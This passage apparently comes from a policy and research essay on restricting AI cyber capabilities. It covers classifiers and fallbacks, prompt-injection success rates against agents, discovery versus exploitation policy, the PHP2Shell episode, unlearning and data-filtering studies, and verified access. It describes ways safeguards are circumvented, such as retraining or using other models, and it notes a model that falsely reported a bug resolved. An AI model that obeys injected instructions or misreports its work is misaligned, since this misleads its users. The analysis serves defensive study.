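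Anthropic also has separate probes that inspect what an agent reads and flag hidden instructions. They cut the first coding attacker's success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% and the stronger one's from 56.87% to 12.80%, counting fallbacks. In the browser test, the probes and a check on the agent's actions together stopped every attack. Customers of Anthropic's own products usually have these protections, but developers who build their own agents on the model may not.

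In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks also did slightly worse on misuse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models used as fallbacks answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic considers this minor because the older models are less able to help with anything dangerous.

Replacing Opus 4.8 with a newer model might not help. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first coding attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts. Sonnet 5, a less capable model with no fallbacks in the first test, resisted both attackers better, with attack success rates of 0.3% and 19%. It would be a safer substitute in this respect, but programmers would notice a larger drop in quality.

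A developer can turn fallbacks off, so that a blocked request ends in a refusal. The agent then stops, which avoids the risk of it obeying hidden instructions but also leaves the job unfinished. If the classifier blocked harmless debugging, somebody has to notice and take over manually.

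## Allowing discovery and blocking exploitation

How often classifiers interrupt people depends partly on what the provider wants them to block. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped trying to keep the public from finding vulnerabilities in source code and concentrated instead on keeping people from turning those vulnerabilities into exploits.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The Hacker News (2026) reported at the June launch that Anthropic had designed Fable 5's original cybersecurity classifier to block vulnerability discovery as well as exploit development. After the model returned in July, Anthropic narrowed the aim to "high-uplift" findings, meaning flaws that other widely available models miss.

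Opus 5, released later that month, went further. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, its classifiers let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but block exploit generation, penetration testing and vulnerability searches in compiled programs. A compiled program, or binary, is the version the computer runs, and customers receive most commercial software only in that form.

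Anthropic's Opus 5 system card presents allowing discovery in source code as the only change from Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5. Allowing discovery probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic also describes Opus 5's classifiers as proportionally less restrictive, which suggests a narrower safety margin.

In September Fable 5.1 got the same permission. According to MacRumors (2026), customers can use the model to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This was a bolder step than the one in July, because Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which was then Anthropic's strongest model for hacking. The permission seems to work in practice. When Anthropic sampled real traffic, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked defensive searches for vulnerabilities less often than Fable 5's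 had, and about as rarely as Opus 5's.

Fable 5.2 followed in November, again with fewer blocks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, lists penetration testing and exploit generation, but not compiled programs, as examples of what Fable 5.2 still blocks.

The new policy also allows the models to review source code for flaws as well as repair it, which removed the inconsistency Katie Moussouris pointed out in June.

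### The case for open discovery

Anthropic argues that discovery helps defenders more than attackers. It cites a long-standing view among security people that when someone reports a flaw responsibly, defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the report. It also quotes the US government's position that responsible disclosure is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

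Both statements are about flaws that somebody reports. A criminal who uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw will keep quiet about it, so the argument also depends on honest people finding and fixing most of the same flaws first. They do have some advantages, since the owners of a program can search it for flaws before publishing it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it.

Firefox is an encouraging example. According to Pogorelec, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round of scanning with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. But Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures, so Firefox still had plenty of bugs for the next model to find, even after heavy searching. Mozilla has engineers to run these scans and fix the bugs they find. An attacker with the same model can just as easily search small projects where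 nobody has time for this work.

The other reason is that repair depends on discovery. In an example from the Opus 5 announcement, Anthropic gave the model a real bug in a popular package manager, a tool that installs other software. Opus 5 traced the cause and also fixed a case that the community's patch had missed, while a competing model fixed only the symptom and reported the bug resolved. Anthropic chose the example to sell a model, but a block on discovery would still have hindered this kind of repair, because Opus 5 had to find the missed case before it could fix it.

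### Finding and exploiting as separate skills

Anthropic's tests suggest that a model's skill at finding flaws can differ a lot from its skill at exploiting them. The policy would achieve little if every model that was good at the first were equally good at the second.

One of the tests, OSS-Fuzz, uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw in fully patched software and take it as far towards an exploit as it can. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. In another test, the model receives crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of Firefox, and tries to turn them into working exploits. It gets five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. Anthropic made this easier than a real attack by leaving out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic published these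 results, all with the safeguards off:

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: trials that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: times the model took full control | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 (52.4%) | 221 (88.4%) | 245 (98.0%) |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took full control about four times as often as Opus 5. This supports Anthropic's choice to allow discovery and block exploitation. The stronger model's lead is in exploitation, and judging by OSS-Fuzz alone, allowing discovery on Fable 5.1 gave the public little beyond what Opus 5 already offered.

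But OSS-Fuzz counts any memory crash as a find, so two models can have equal rates even if one finds subtler flaws. A later test shows a clearer gap. Of 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, though some of the vulnerabilities may have been in the models' training data. Pogorelec also reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

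In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, since the classifiers triggered throughout its tests of hacking ability and Opus 4.8 did the work. That conclusion doesn't quite fit the new policy, because the task in all four reported tests is to produce an exploit. Someone who asks only for the flaws in a piece of source code should get an answer from Fable 5.1 itself, and the tests don't measure how much better that answer is than Opus 4.8's.

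### From patch to exploit

Anyone who can use a model to find and fix software flaws also gets information they could use to write exploits. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could automatically derive exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches that fixed them. In 2026 Anthropic found that a Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Axios.

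ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures the same step on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and a patch, and has to build an exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, was able to run arbitrary code in 222 of 410 attempts (54%).

Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can work from patches and public reports, and says this is why it blocks automatic exploit generation. The block therefore matters far more under the new policy. If it works, an attacker with no other strong model has to do the hardest part by hand, and defenders get more time to install the patch. Anthropic says it has found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

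However, the attacker can use another model to exploit a flaw that Fable found. In the Firefox results, Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5.1 at exploitation, but without its safeguards it still succeeded in about half its attempts. An unrestricted model of similar ability from another developer would therefore be a serious tool for someone who already had the crashes.

### Where a test becomes an exploit

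The policy also needs to distinguish exploits from tests that check a repair, but the two can overlap. For instance, the shop programmer's test triggers the flaw in any unpatched copy.

For memory errors, a provider can naturally draw the line at the crash, allowing code that causes one and blocking code that goes further. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 measurable steps, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash to running arbitrary code, and a normal test of a repair needs only the early steps. Some risk remains, because an attacker can take a server offline just by crashing it, and Anthropic puts denial of service in its prohibited category.

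Many other flaws have no such series of steps. Suppose the shop's website shows an order to anyone who enters its number, without checking whose order it is. A proper test signs in as one customer, requests another customer's order and passes only if the site refuses. On the unpatched site, the same test returns the other customer's name and address, which is the whole attack. The provider therefore can't let the programmer confirm the repair without also allowing an exploit. Hiding the test would hardly help anyway, since a plain description of the flaw is enough to carry out the attack.

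Blocking exploitation works best for complicated memory errors, where turning a crash into control of the machine takes a lot of skilled work. It works worst for simple access-control mistakes, which are also the ones attackers least need a strong model to exploit.

### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic treats searches of compiled programs differently because they are more commonly an offensive technique. Software owners usually have the source code, while an outsider looking for a way in often has only the compiled version. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for such a search, but gives no figures on how many.

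Whether a user has the source code is better evidence of who is asking than anything the user writes about their own intentions. But a rule based on source code access doesn't protect open-source software such as the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, because attackers have the same code as everyone else. It gives quite a lot of protection to a company that keeps its code secret. It also makes it harder to work from patches for closed software, since those patches usually arrive in compiled form.

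Some defenders have only the compiled version of the software. A hospital that buys a patient monitor may want to know whether the device is safe to connect to its network, but the manufacturer is unlikely to share the source code. Under the general rules, Fable won't search the device's software for flaws, so the hospital would need verified access or another tool.

The rule depends on purpose as well as on the form of the code. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as a harmless use, and malware is often compiled. Fable may therefore analyze a compiled program to explain what it does, but not to find its weaknesses. Both tasks involve much of the same reading, so the classifier has to distinguish them by the request and the direction the work takes. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 5, a less capable model with its own safeguards, failed to block some of the searches for weaknesses in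 compiled programs.

### Withholding only what others cannot provide

Under the July rule, the provider withheld only findings that other models would miss. This makes sense for a single provider, because refusing help that people can get elsewhere inconveniences its customers and stops hardly any attackers. But it also makes what the provider withholds depend on other companies' decisions. If two cautious companies have models that can find a certain flaw, and each waits for the other to release that ability, both will keep withholding it. Once a third company releases an equally good model without restrictions, the rule no longer requires the first two to withhold the ability. The least restrictive capable provider effectively sets the level of restriction for everyone, and nobody ever has to decide whether the ability is safe to release.

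Anthropic's releases can also change the comparison. Within weeks of publishing the rule, the company released Opus 5, which found flaws in OSS-Fuzz at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5, and anyone could use it to search source code for flaws. After that, a cheaper public model could presumably find many of the flaws that only a Mythos-class model could have found in June. This may be part of why Anthropic began allowing discovery on Fable 5.1 in September, though the system card doesn't say so.

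It is unclear how much of the July rule still applies. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card says that the classifiers still block the high-risk category for general users, and the July definition of that category includes flaws that other models can't easily find. But the card also says that everyone may search source code. The two statements conflict when a flaw in source code is very subtle. The most natural reading is that Anthropic no longer tries to judge how hard such a flaw is to find. If so, Fable can now give anyone the kind of finding that Anthropic wanted to withhold in July.

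Dropping the judgement would be understandable, because a classifier can hardly make it during a conversation. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with other models after the Amazon report because it already knew what the flaws were. Running rival models on every live request would be slow and expensive, and it would send customers' private code to competitors.

Even a careful comparison could come out either way. Suppose a rival model finds a flaw once in twenty attempts. An ordinary user who tries once will probably conclude that the rival can't find it, while a patient attacker can pay for twenty attempts. The result also depends on how much help each model gets, because finding a flaw is much easier in the right file than in a million lines of code. The term "widely available" doesn't specify how many models must succeed, or at what price.

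A relative rule is easier to apply after the model has answered. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks starts with how far a technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A technique that takes them no further gets the lowest rating, however general or easy to discover it is. "Fix this code" would presumably get that rating on the published evidence. Assessors can raise a rating when a single result is serious enough, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They can work this way because they have a finished answer and time to test it, but by then the person who asked has the answer too.

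### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The case became known as PHP2Shell.

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*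 (2026).

Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Details of that flaw also got out before the planned date, so AI is not the only cause of messy disclosures. Moussouris thinks the difference now is that more people are using AI to audit the same basic software. She expects many more disclosures that many organisations have to coordinate.

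The case mostly supports open discovery. The people who found the flaws reported them, and the PHP developers fixed them. If every provider had blocked discovery, both flaws might still be in PHP, where an attacker with an unrestricted model or enough patience could find them. A block by Anthropic alone would have changed nothing, since the researchers used other companies' models.

But even a successful search forced site owners to respond to an emergency at short notice, and visitors temporarily lost access to some sites. The recorded harm was small for flaws in such widely used software, but five days is a short time to judge by, and someone who broke into a real site undetected would have had no reason to report it.

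The decoy servers also show that working exploits existed within five days of the fixes. The attackers may have written them with AI or by hand. PHP is open source, so anyone could compare the old code with the new. A website stayed exposed until its owner installed the update.

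## Removing the capability from the model itself

Filters and classifiers leave a model's abilities intact, so anyone who gets past them can use those abilities. If a developer could remove vulnerability discovery from a public model's weights, a jailbreak could not unlock it, and nobody would have to guess a user's purpose from the wording of a request. The restriction would also stay in place when people run an open-weight model without the developer's filters.

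Developers can try to remove a capability at different points in training. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns from the unwanted material. They can train the model on everything and then train it further to remove a particular piece of knowledge or skill, which is called unlearning. Or they can confine what the model learns from the unwanted material to a small group of weights and set those weights to zero at the end of training. Researchers have had real success with each approach, mostly in biology. It is much less clear that any of them would work for removing the ability to find flaws in code.

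### Unlearning with RMU

To measure unlearning, researchers needed a test of dangerous knowledge that was safe to publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of truly dangerous knowledge. More than half are about cybersecurity. These follow the stages of an attack and focus on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Some require reasoning about a piece of code.

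The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. When a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target and holds those for ordinary text where they were. It does this by training the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the goal:

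```
L        = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖ M_new(t) − c·u ‖²        over tokens t of hazardous text
L_retain = average of ‖ M_new(t) − M_old(t) ‖²   over tokens t of ordinary text
```

M_new(t) is the list of activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_old(t) is the same list in an unchanged copy of the original model. u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α sets how much weight training gives to preserving ordinary abilities. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance.

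Suppose a toy model had only two activations per token. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (0.2, 0.5) is then at a squared distance of about 90, and training reduces that distance by moving the activations towards (6, 8). Other hazardous tokens move to the same place, so the later layers receive little information to distinguish them. Li and colleagues found that changing three neighbouring layers was enough.

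They applied RMU to three open-weight models. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

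RMU removed about five sixths of Zephyr's margin above guessing in both subjects and lowered its general knowledge score by one point. The three older methods tested did much worse. One cut the general knowledge score to 44.7% and still left the biology score at 59.5%.

The cybersecurity result is less impressive than the biology one because the models had less cybersecurity capability to remove. Zephyr started only 19 points above guessing, and a model that answers fewer than half of four-option questions correctly is unlikely to be much use for finding new flaws.

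The small loss of general knowledge is also misleading, because it was measured on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, a fall from 70% to 25% in computer security alone would lower the total by less than one point. After RMU, scores held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU unlearns too much, because it removes introductory knowledge of those last two subjects along with the hazardous knowledge. Introductory computer security includes bounds checks like the one missing from the shop's product page.

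The researchers had collected harmless texts on biology and computing that could have protected those neighbouring subjects. But they found that RMU worked better when the ordinary text was quite unlike the hazardous text, since similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. This illustrates the difficulty with a shared capability, since the examples that would protect the permitted use also restore the restricted one. They did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

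RMU did withstand one kind of attack, an automated search for a jailbreak. On two test questions, the search got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Further training, however, has often brought unlearned knowledge back. Deeb and Roger reported this in 2024, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confirmed it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where a model treated with RMU returned to its old level in biology after 50 training steps.

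Li and colleagues excluded retraining from the threats they wanted to stop, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it deploys a model. That is reasonable for a model like Fable, whose users can't retrain it, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, for which removal would be most valuable.

### Leaving material out of the training data

If a model never learns a piece of knowledge, there is nothing hidden in its weights for further training to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale than earlier open research. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights).

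The researchers trained some of the models without text related to biological threats. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

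The filtered models knew far less about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They tested the models more carefully than most researchers do, because a model can guess many of the WMDP answers without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The researchers therefore left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

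A model that merely lacked the facts could still score 46% by picking the longest answer, so an RMU model that scores about 31% has probably lost some of its ability to process the question. This fits with its gibberish output and with the way RMU scrambles activations.

The filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a determined group could continue for much longer. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the other safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

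The filtered models could, however, use the missing facts when somebody supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text much as RMU does, largely prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts. Every defence failed when retraining was combined with supplied text.

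O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model offers little uplift if it only repeats what a search engine has just found, since the person could have read the page directly. This reasoning works well for facts. With code, however, the person supplies the program without knowing where its flaw is, and the model finds it.

Filters also make mistakes, which are hard to correct once a model has trained for months on the filtered data. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Losing some harmless virology papers does little damage to a general-purpose model. But a filter for vulnerability discovery would have to search bug reports, code reviews, patches and tests, which are also the best material for teaching a model to repair software. Kernel developers often can't tell whether a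 bug they have fixed was a vulnerability, so it is hard to see how anyone could label millions of patches correctly. Even an accurate filter would leave correct code in the training data, and a model that has seen thousands of functions with bounds checks can notice when a check is missing.

Several large developers say they filter harmful content out of their training data, but none of those that O'Brien and colleagues examined had published precise details of what they removed or how they measured success.

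### Weights that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues tried to get the durability of filtering without needing perfect labels. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but steers that learning into a part of the network set aside for it.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each block of the network, they reserved the weights of one of 32 attention heads (components that relate the words of a text to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other internal units. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights could change. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change any weight.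 After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of English and Spanish children's stories and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

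In models trained on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for any given loss of other knowledge. It used about 5% more computing power. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, seven times as many as with RMU and the same number as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

Every method made the model worse at those neighbouring subjects. Even a filter that removed only the biology articles did so, because biology helps with medicine. SGTM did more damage than that narrow filter and less than the strict one. The damage would presumably be greater with code. If text about finding vulnerabilities trained the reserved weights, ordinary text about debugging would train them too, because it resembles the labelled text so closely. Deleting those weights would then remove the ability to debug, because of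 the same tendency that makes up for missing labels in biology.

The experiments also used very small models. Models of that size can't give meaningful answers to the WMDP questions, so Shilov and colleagues judged success by how well the model predicted biology text. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

One practical advantage is that a single training run produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a related design in which the developer keeps the reserved part instead of deleting it. It would be a small expert module for a risky subject, with a gate that opens when the model needs it. An open gate would show that an answer draws on restricted knowledge, and the system could then check whether the user has permission. The proposal builds on gradient routing, the family of methods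 that includes SGTM, but it is theoretical and the paper reports no experiments.

A gate of this kind would avoid the mismatch between a strong model and a weaker classifier that monitors it, since the model's own activity would show which module it was using. That seems workable for Wybitul's example of a question about the surface proteins of viruses. Wybitul also suggests leaving general programming open and restricting cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks. But answering a general programming question, such as why a large program crashes, may require the restricted module, so the gate would open during an ordinary repair.

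### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Retraining a model on filtered data removes a capability durably but takes far more compute than unlearning, which is easy to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise between the two methods.

To study why unlearning fails, researchers trained one small model on everything and another, the oracle, on data without the unwanted material. Then they trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they retrained both on the unwanted material, the imitator learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. So two models can behave the same way while one of them still holds the ability in its weights.

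This suggested a remedy. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, which suppresses the unwanted behaviour, and then distils the result into a new model, which copies the behaviour it sees and never acquires what the old one was suppressing. Because training from random weights is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

```
new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise
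```

Here α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them with noise, and β sets the strength of the noise. This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to bring back, but the repair then takes more training. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining needs and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

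Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. For the WMDP questions, the researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The method made biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their limited budget, since they distilled on a tiny fraction of the amount of text Google had used. They may well be right, and a large developer could check, as many already distil their big models into cheaper ones.

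One artificial task comes closer to removing a skill than anything in the biology experiments. The researchers taught a model arithmetic and then removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After distillation, the removed operations were slow to return.

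A skill can therefore be removed from a model, at least a small one. But multiplication is a convenient skill to remove, because a developer can do it without harming addition, which doesn't depend on it. With code, the developer wants to keep repair, which does depend on the skill to be removed. This is like removing addition while trying to keep long multiplication, which requires adding.

### Facts and skills

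The dangerous knowledge in the biology experiments is mostly facts found in particular documents. A typical WMDP question is which mutations researchers observed when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. A model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers is unlikely to work out the answer, and it doesn't need the answer to explain a cholesterol reading.

The model finds the flaw in the shop's code by reading the function and reasoning about it, as it would to explain the function, extend it or translate it into another language. No comparable document tells it where the flaw is. Everything it needs to know about this program is in the prompt, as in the test where O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts and the filtered models used them. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came out of general progress in coding and reasoning is consistent with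 this.

Without the security literature, the model might not know the error's name or that attackers look for it, and it could not recognise a flaw by its resemblance to a famous one. It would probably still see that a list of ten items numbered from 0 has no item 10. It would be worse at explaining why the repair matters, which is what a defender most needs from it and also the easiest part for an attacker to look up.

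Expert work relies more on special knowledge. Turning a memory error into control of a browser takes detailed knowledge of how the browser lays out its memory and how its defences fail, which most programmers never need. Removal could therefore work better for exploitation than for discovery. Some subtle flaws also take special knowledge to find, so a developer might be able to weaken expert-level discovery without affecting the model's ability to help a beginner with a bounds check. But the maintainers of a kernel or a video library also need expert-level help.

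Li and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity knowledge is so often dual-use that unlearning it may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest keeping an unaltered model for approved users. Wybitul similarly objects that unlearning removes knowledge regardless of who is asking.

None of these studies removed vulnerability discovery from a model and then checked whether it could still debug. The usual measurements haven't changed much. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusal, still uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU and tests on Zephyr-7B. These scores make unlearning methods easy to compare, but they don't show whether a model can find or fix a flaw in a program it has never seen.

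### What a proper test would measure

A convincing test would give the same model two tasks on real code that was not in its training data. The first would be to find flaws without being told where they are, with credit only for an input that triggers a flaw or an exact explanation of its cause. The second would be to repair bugs, some related to security and some not. People would have to review the patches by hand, because many patches in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues passed every automatic check without fixing the defect.

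The test would also need untreated models for comparison. Suppose the original model finds 80 of 100 hidden flaws and repairs 70 of 100 reported bugs, and after treatment it finds 20 and repairs 30. If a smaller, untreated model also finds 20 and repairs 30, the treatment has only made the original model weaker overall, and the developer could have released the smaller one instead. A selective method would have to produce a model that finds 20 and repairs, say, 65.

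The wording of a test also affects its result. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but would fix it, so a test that only asked for vulnerabilities would have wrongly recorded the ability as missing. Testers should present each flaw both as a security question and as a crash. They should also give the treated model further training, because Lee and colleagues showed that two models with the same outputs can differ in what their weights retain. And they should let the model consult a security textbook, to check whether it can regain the ability by reading.

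Repairing a crash of unknown cause includes finding the flaw, so removal could at most produce a model that repairs flaws when shown where they are but can't find them itself. A company could still use such a model by running conventional scanning tools and giving it their reports. The model would be much less useful to the shop's programmer, who has an error message and no idea what caused it.

### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

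Anthropic has tried something like this on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic said that the new model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower them more than the model's other abilities. The post doesn't describe the method, which could have been filtering, unlearning or leaving out certain training exercises.

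Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 at coding but little, if at all, at hacking. Anthropic called it a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* reports scores of 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which both test whether a model can resolve reported problems in real software projects. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6 and nowhere near that of Mythos Preview. gentic.news reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

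The Decoder presented this as a deliberate throttling of the model's cyber capabilities. The numbers are compatible with that reading, because if hacking skill normally rises with coding skill, a model that codes better but hacks no better may have had something held back. But the only way to be sure would be to compare it with a second Opus 4.7, trained identically except for the attempt to reduce those capabilities, and Anthropic has published no such comparison. Another possible explanation is that the coding gains came in areas that matter little to an attacker. SWE-bench tasks also include a description of the problem, so a high score doesn't show whether the model kept its ability to find unknown flaws.

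Other evidence suggests the reduction was modest. Opus 4.7 could still write the demonstration exploit from the Amazon report, though so could the much smaller Haiku 4.5. On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic also introduced a command for its coding agent that reads a programmer's changes and flags bugs that a careful reviewer would catch. Anthropic couldn't remove much of a model's ability to find flaws without making this service worse.

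Anthropic didn't rely only on training to limit Opus 4.7's cyber capability. It also put classifiers in front of the model to block prohibited and high-risk requests. The capability soon began to grow again. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, the next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests, and that with safeguards, the two were about equal.

Anthropic describes Opus 5, released in July, as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks. It was still better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities, but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes its weakness in attack partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. That would fit the idea that finding vulnerabilities comes with general coding ability, while exploiting them takes something extra that a developer might be able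 to leave out.

Leaving out training in writing exploits can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no explicit training in it either. A capable enough model may learn to exploit flaws without being trained to, just as weaker models learned to find them.

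## Verified access and products that return only results

Removing an ability from a model's weights would take it away from defenders too. Under tiered access, a provider keeps the ability in the model but offers it only to verified users. This gives the provider reliable information about who is making a request, in addition to a classifier's assessment of the request itself.

In the earlier example, 999 maintainers and one attacker send the same message. Suppose the provider invites them all to apply for verified access. Perhaps 400 of the maintainers apply and 380 pass, while the attacker has a one in twenty chance of passing with false papers. The expected share of attackers among the people the provider helps falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 7,600, but 619 maintainers still get no help. These numbers are invented, but every real programme faces the same trade-off, because stricter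 checks keep out more maintainers as well as more attackers.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and gained more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

A company applies by describing its security work and what it wants the model for. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that the identity-checking company Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI decides which tier and models it may use. After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for particular groups or projects, and employees who sign in to the coding agent Codex through ChatGPT must also turn it on themselves. Someone who steals an account from a group without this access,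 such as the marketing department, therefore gets only the standard model.

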